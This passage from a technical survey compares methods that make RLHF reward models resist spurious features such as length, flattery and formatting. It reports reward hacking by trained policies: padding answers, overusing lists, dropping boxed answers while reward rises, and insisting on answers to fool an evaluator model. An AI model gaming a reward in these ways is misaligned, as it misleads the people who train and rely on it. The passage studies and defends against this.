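| Feature matches the choice in | Information about the choice | Feature survives if $\beta$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of pairs | 0.029 bits | 0.04 |
| 66% of pairs | 0.075 bits | 0.10 |
| 80% of pairs | 0.278 bits | 0.36 |
| 90% of pairs | 0.531 bits | 0.64 |

If length matches the choice in 66% of pairs, as ODIN reports, it sits almost exactly on the threshold for being kept at InfoRM's best setting, $\beta = 0.1$. A slightly larger $\beta$ would remove it, and a smaller one would let more of it through. This fits Miao and colleagues' results, in which MOP rose sharply late in training whenever $\beta$ was below 0.1. At 0.1, InfoRM would easily keep a flattering phrase that matched the choice in 80% of pairs but would discard a genuine sign of quality that matched in only 60%.

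Real features overlap, so these thresholds are only a guide. A weak feature may survive because it is useful in combination with others. A strong one may drop out if another feature already supplies the same information. But raising $\beta$ cannot selectively remove spurious features, because it removes weak predictors first, whether they are spurious or not.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested InfoRM independently and found that the policy's bias rose during training with it too, because the reward model itself preferred biased responses.

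One remedy is to change the data so that spurious features predict preference less well. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) does this with ties, choosing those that most reduce the reward model's reliance on spurious features. If two answers of different lengths are equally good, a tie between them is evidence that length does not matter.

### Naming the biases to remove

Another remedy is to specify which features the reward model should ignore. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that InfoRM cannot guarantee the removal of a bias because its objective does not refer to one. Their method, DIR, keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and adds a penalty on the mutual information between the reward model's prediction and a specified bias $b$.

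For length, $b$ records whether the chosen answer is the longer one. DIR trains a small classifier to predict $b$ from the difference between the two answers' latent representations. The penalty is the classifier's average log-probability for the correct label of each pair, minus its average log-probability for labels taken from random pairs. Training alternates between fitting the classifier and updating the reward model to lower this penalty. If the classifier can do no better than chance, the penalty is zero. If $b$ is evenly split and the classifier predicts with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, the penalty is 0.88 nats, although the true mutual information is 0.37 nats.

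The reward model's prediction depends only on the latent representations, so it cannot contain more information about $b$ than they do. The penalty is therefore an upper bound on the information about $b$ in the prediction, provided that the classifier is good enough. A weak classifier would miss some of the information in the representations, and the bound would no longer be guaranteed.

Li and colleagues compared DIR with InfoRM by planting a flattering phrase, "Yes, you are right.", in a preference dataset. In the most heavily contaminated version, 80% of the data was affected. They varied how often the phrase appeared in the chosen answer, with the rejected answer getting it at the complementary rate. They then measured accuracy on clean pairs and again after adding the phrase to every rejected answer:

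| Chance of the phrase in the chosen answer | Standard | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86.4% → 79.7% | 86.4% → 84.0% | 87.2% → 86.2% |
| 50% | 86.3% → 85.3% | 86.3% → 87.5% | 86.2% → 90.3% |
| 30% | 82.3% → 90.7% | 89.5% → 91.9% | 88.0% → 92.2% |

When the phrase was correlated with the chosen response, the standard model lost 6.7 points of accuracy, InfoRM lost 2.4 and DIR lost 1.0. InfoRM's bottleneck therefore considerably weakened the spurious feature without a label for it, and DIR, which was given the feature explicitly, weakened it further. But a reward that ignored the phrase would have the same accuracy before and after. DIR's accuracy rose by about 4 points in the other two rows, more than InfoRM's did, so its reward still responded to the phrase. Some of this may be because the network had already learned to penalize the phrase in earlier training.

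DIR was more clearly successful with formatting. Li and colleagues added pairs to the training data, about 2% of the total, that favoured bold text or lists over the same content without them. The standard reward model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. With DIR these figures fell to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. An earlier method that penalises correlation did about as well, at 50.5% and 53.0%, so this test does not show that mutual information is the better penalty.

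For length, DIR lowered the correlation between reward and token count on RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark, only from 0.533 to 0.468. This correlation pools answers, whereas DIR's length label compares the two answers in a pair, so it is a poor measure of DIR, and the effect on policies is more informative. Training Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with DIR raised average accuracy over nine benchmarks from 62.8% to 66.2% and shortened answers to a set of hard prompts from 754 tokens to 679.

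The penalty's weight $\lambda$ needs tuning, as the length penalty's does. Li and colleagues recommend $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 10$, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 64.4% on RM-Bench's hard pairs but fell from 88.9% to 74.9% on its easy pairs, where simple cues usually point to the better answer. Lamparth and colleagues cite a similar drawback for two-head designs like ODIN's. Bu and colleagues found in 2025 that separating out length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

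DIR also needs a label for every bias, so it cannot remove the unknown ones that InfoRM was meant to catch. More labels can be added, but the corrections can interfere with one another. Li and colleagues measured accuracy with the phrase added to the rejected answers and 40% of the data contaminated. The standard model scored 82.6%. Removing flattery alone raised accuracy to 88.6%, but removing length and flattery together raised it only to 84.4%.

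## How do these designs compare with ensembles and other defences?

Developers can also train several reward models separately and combine their scores into one. Like InfoRM, such an ensemble needs no list of biases. It relies on the models making different mistakes, so that if one scores an answer too highly, the others are less likely to do the same.

### Combining scores or weights

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested three rules for combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$: the mean, the worst case (the lowest score), and the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance:

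$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \min_i r_i, \qquad \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_k)$$

Suppose three reward models all measure quality correctly but add different bonuses for length: 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 per 100 tokens. With $\lambda = 1$, the answers from the original example get these scores:

| | Three scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
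| A (quality 3.0, 200 tokens) | 3.4, 4.0, 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.76 |
| B (quality 2.5, 400 tokens) | 3.3, 4.5, 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.54 |
| A with 200 tokens of filler | 3.8, 5.0, 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 4.04 |

The mean still puts B ahead of A. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty put A ahead, because the models' scores differ more for longer answers. But all three rules reward padding. Under the worst-case rule, each 100 tokens of filler adds 0.2 without limit, while under the variance penalty, padding no longer helps beyond about 420 tokens. If all three models had the same bonus of 0.5, their scores would always match, and every rule would reproduce the original proxy reward.

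WARM, which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, averages the ensemble members' weights instead of their scores. This produces a single network, so policy training takes no more compute than with one reward model. If the members differed only in their final linear layer, the averaged network would give exactly their mean score, including their average length bonus.

### Errors that every member shares

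Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined how much the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out preference data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, so they were weaker checks on one another.

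Each reward model's scores for a prompt include an arbitrary constant. This is harmless with one model, but in an ensemble a model could have the lowest score just because of its constant. To address this, the researchers added a small penalty that pulled the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Ensembles of five reward models helped. With the largest models and best-of-$n$ sampling, summaries chosen by a single reward model had an 85.3% win rate against the SFT model's summaries, as scored by a larger reward model. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and to 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. The rule for combining scores mattered less, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

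Some reward hacking remained even when the ensemble members were pretrained separately. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and gave fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble can estimate its uncertainty well near the training data, but far from the data its members may all make the same error. Because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, a developer checking the preference data for spurious features would probably have missed this one.

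Making an ensemble's members more varied does not necessarily solve the problem. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator language model would say "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The trained model had learned to repeat its answer and insist it was the only logical conclusion.

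The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators from different developers, one of which was the model in training. Averaging logarithms is fairly cautious. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the result is equivalent to 31%, whereas averaging the probabilities would give 75%. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Showing the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts worked better than the ensemble and largely prevented the collapse.

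### InfoRM's results against ensembles and the KL penalty

In 2024, Miao and colleagues compared InfoRM with an ensemble that used the variance penalty and with WARM. GPT-4 judged the policies' answers, and the remaining comparisons were ties:

| Prompts | InfoRM vs ensemble | InfoRM vs WARM |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 43.1% to 23.8% | 41.1% to 25.5% |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 49.3% to 15.9% | 49.3% to 12.2% |
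| AlpacaFarm | 37.3% to 24.9% | 30.3% to 29.2% |
| Reddit summaries | 61.4% to 10.5% | 63.1% to 18.3% |

InfoRM won every comparison except the one with WARM on AlpacaFarm, whose prompts come from outside the training data, where the two were level. InfoRM can also be combined with ensembles or WARM. On Anthropic-Helpful, an ensemble with InfoRM's bottleneck beat the ordinary ensemble by 48.7% to 15.6%, and WARM with the bottleneck beat ordinary WARM by 47.6% to 17.2%. Both margins are larger than InfoRM's own, which suggests that averaging improves on the bottleneck alone, but the researchers did not compare the combinations with InfoRM directly.

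In that experiment, the policy trained on two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt. Miao and colleagues (2025) call this a low-risk setting because harmlessness prompts are more prone to reward hacking. Their main experiments use equal numbers of each, and InfoRM again beat WARM and all three kinds of ensemble on four language models and four sets of prompts. No rule for combining the ensemble's scores was consistently the hardest to beat. On Anthropic-Helpful, the hardest to beat was the worst-case score with Llama2-7B and the mean with Mistral-7B.

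A standard reward model with a KL penalty, a much simpler defence, beat InfoRM without IBL (its penalty on outliers) on harmlessness with two of the four models tested. On Anthropic-Harmless, InfoRM won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8% with Qwen2.5-7B, and won 25.1% and lost 27.3% with Llama3-8B. It also lost on a second set of safety prompts with both models. It won with Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B.

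However, the KL penalty left those policies less helpful than InfoRM's, which beat them on helpfulness prompts by 62.1% to 14.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and by 63.1% to 12.1% on Llama3-8B.

Adding IBL to InfoRM turned both harmlessness defeats into wins, by 33.9% to 27.1% on Qwen2.5-7B and 42.1% to 18.8% on Llama3-8B. Adding a KL penalty instead would have achieved much of this. On Qwen2.5-7B, InfoRM with IBL beat InfoRM with a KL penalty by only 31.6% to 27.5% on harmlessness, but by 51.2% to 17.0% on helpfulness. IBL's main advantage over a KL penalty is therefore that it protects the policy while giving up less helpfulness.

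InfoRM's developers produced all of these results. *Alignment Tampering* independently tested WARM and InfoRM, and neither stopped the policy's bias from growing.

### A sigmoid on the reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested ODIN and WARM alongside several ways of transforming a finished reward model's scores. Their own proposal, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares an answer's score $r$ with the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of an answer that the SFT model gives to the same prompt:

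$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the policy's answer to an SFT answer. PAR averages this estimate over ten SFT answers by default, but using only one worked about as well.

Suppose the SFT model's answer is A, which scored 4.0. The policy gets 0.50 for writing A and 0.62 for writing B, so PAR still gives the worse answer a higher reward. With a single reference answer, PAR never changes the order of two answers to a prompt, but it reduces the reward gained from further exploitation. Padding A with 200 tokens raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.73. The next 200 tokens add 0.15, and the 200 after that add 0.07. Under the original proxy, each step adds a full point.

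This limit also makes PPO more stable. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make its predictions unreliable. Fu and colleagues prove that with PAR the variance of the total reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. At the value they used, $\gamma = 0.999$, this bound is a million, which is too loose to be useful, so the evidence for PAR comes from the experiments.

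They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the answers with the SFT model's. These are the results on AlpacaEval after one pass through the data, with win rates adjusted for length:

| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, for reference | 50.0% | 899 |
| Standard | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 |
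| WARM | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Min-max scaling maps rewards to a range of 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest scores seen so far. During a second pass through the data, the win rates of WARM and min-max scaling fell, while PAR's stayed high.

ODIN's failure is striking because its policy wrote the longest answers of all. The quality head may still have rewarded other features that long answers contain more of. Some answers from the policy trained with the standard reward were incoherent strings of impressive technical words. If ODIN's quality head also rewarded such words, longer answers would still have earned more reward.

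The test in Fu and colleagues may have been unusually hard on ODIN. The standard reward failed almost as completely, and the methods used the same PPO settings, with a weak KL penalty. Raising that penalty also improved the win rate with the standard reward. The results in *ODIN* came from the best of many settings. The test shows that ODIN does not reliably prevent reward hacking, but not how well it would do after similar tuning.

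PAR did little to improve the best policy reached during training, and mainly made the timing of stopping less important. With PPO on a second dataset, it prevented a decline or collapse in three of four base models. The fourth, Qwen3-4B, did not collapse with the standard reward either. When Llama3.1-8B was trained with GRPO, which has no critic, the win rate fell even with PAR, ending near 62% compared with 52% for the standard reward. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, reached about 74%.

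### CausalRM and InfoRM's failure in mathematics

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CausalRM, which separately stores the kind of information that InfoRM's bottleneck discards. An encoder turns the reward model's latent representation into two smaller vectors. The first has 128 coordinates and is meant to hold the causal factors, which determine an answer's quality. The second has 512 and is meant to hold non-causal factors such as length or flattery. The reward is a weighted sum of the causal coordinates only.

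The causal vector is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and a bottleneck like InfoRM's. A decoder must rebuild the original representation from the two vectors together, so that neither can end up carrying no information. An adversary network is trained to predict the annotators' choice from the non-causal vector. The encoder is trained to make this prediction fail, which removes information about the choice from that vector. A second bottleneck limits how much information the non-causal vector can hold.

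This alone does not make the first vector causal. Where length helps predict the annotators' choices, the adversary pushes information about length out of the non-causal vector. The decoder still needs that information, so training favours encoding it in the vector that sets the reward. The bottleneck discourages this, but like InfoRM's, it penalises useful information as well as spurious information. The researchers prove that the causal factors can be recovered under certain conditions, but ordinary preference data may not meet them.

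CausalRM was less sensitive to spurious features than InfoRM. When the researchers added an agreeable opening phrase mostly to the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the standard reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM.

The policies differed most in mathematics. All started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained with PPO, and a program checked their final answers:

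| Reward model | GSM8K and MATH | Five other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 74.0% | 89.6% |

Training with InfoRM left the policy far worse than it was before reinforcement learning, although InfoRM's accuracy as a reward model was within two points of the standard model's. Yang and colleagues traced the drop to format. The policy increasingly wrote truncated solutions without the box for the final answer, so the program had no answer to check. Some of these solutions may have contained sound reasoning, so the figures probably overstate the loss of mathematical ability. Even so, the policy's reward kept rising while it stopped doing what the task required.

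The bottleneck itself may explain this. If nearly all the correct and incorrect solutions in the training data had a boxed answer, the box would not help predict which solution was preferred, and training would not push InfoRM to encode it. A policy could then drop the box without losing reward. The baseline reward models also favoured shorter solutions, which would encourage truncation. Yang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

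The CausalRM paper did not tune InfoRM for mathematics. It used the settings InfoRM's developers recommend, which come from dialogue and include a bottleneck weight of 0.1. CausalRM's bottleneck had a weight of 0.001, and its accuracy in mathematics fell when the weight was raised to 0.01, so InfoRM might have done much better with a weaker bottleneck. The test of whether splitting the representation helps may have the same problem. Removing the split gives exactly InfoRM's accuracy on every mathematics benchmark, so the test may have changed the bottleneck weight as well as the split.

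InfoRM did not collapse on dialogue. On prompts like the training data, CausalRM's policy won 45.5% of comparisons with InfoRM's policy and lost 16.9%. Its margin over the standard reward model's policy was larger, with 54.8% won and 12.1% lost. As with PAR, these results come from researchers proposing a rival method, who had more reason to tune their own design than the others.

### Rewriting the preference data

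*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, which keeps an ordinary reward model and changes its training data. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, and then rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of them. The original and the rewrite form a new preference pair, which trains the reward model to respond to that quality.

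A rewrite may also change the length or style, so Crome adds a second kind of pair, which attaches two answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If neither A nor B answers the new question, a reward model with the original length bonus still gives B a 73% chance of being preferred. Training on these ties moves that probability towards 50%, without anyone having to identify length as the problem.

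The method depends on the language model correctly identifying what makes an answer good. A reward model that learns to ignore length in irrelevant answers may still be influenced by it in relevant ones. On the reward-model benchmark RewardBench, Srivastava and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 5.4% on average and 13.2% on safety. They also report better results from best-of-$n$ sampling.

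### ODIN and InfoRM side by side

Yang and colleagues tested both ODIN and InfoRM as reward models. On mathematics pairs like the training data, ODIN's accuracy was 68.8% and InfoRM's was 66.1%. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the figures were 83.2% and 82.5%. In the dialogue test with the planted phrase, they scored almost the same, 66.7% and 66.8%, even though only ODIN was given the feature to separate. But the researchers trained policies only with InfoRM, so their study does not show which better prevents reward hacking.

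The experiments in the table below used different models, data and judges, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. Crome's headline figures are maximum gains, so the table has no worst-result entry for it.

| Method | What it must be told | Extra cost | Best reported result | Worst reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Nothing about biases | Running the SFT model during training | Beat InfoRM 37.8% to 29.7% on harmlessness | Lost to InfoRM 62.1% to 14.7% on helpfulness with the same model |
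| Ensemble | Nothing about biases | Training and running several reward models | 90% win rate, against 85.3% for one model | Lists rose from about 8% to 50% of answers |
| WARM | Nothing about biases | Training several reward models, running one | 60.7% win rate, against 0.1% for the standard reward | Win rate fell in the second pass |
| ODIN | A measure of each spurious feature | One more head | Better win scores than the standard reward at lengths from 210 tokens | 0% win rate, with answers four times the SFT length |
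| InfoRM | Nothing about biases | A small added network | Beat the standard reward 75.5% to 8.6% on helpfulness | Mathematics accuracy fell from 66.9% to 48.0% |
| InfoRM with IBL | Typical SFT answers | Also measuring each answer's distance from these | Beat the standard reward 80.9% to 7.8% on helpfulness | Level with plain InfoRM on AlpacaFarm, 28.6% to 27.6% |
| DIR | A label for each bias | A small classifier during training | Preference for bold text fell from 89.0% to 51.2% | Too strong a penalty cut accuracy on easy pairs from 88.9% to 74.9% |
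| PAR | Nothing about biases | Scoring at least one SFT answer per prompt | 70.8% win rate, against 0.1% for the standard reward | Slightly worse than the standard reward on Qwen3-4B with GRPO |
| CausalRM | Nothing about biases | 6.5 hours of reward-model training instead of 6.2 | Mathematics accuracy of 74.0%, against 67.8% for the standard reward | Less accurate than the standard model on MATH pairs, 58.4% to 60.2% |
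| Crome | Qualities that matter, named by a language model | Generating and filtering new training pairs | Accuracy up by as much as 13.2% on safety | — |
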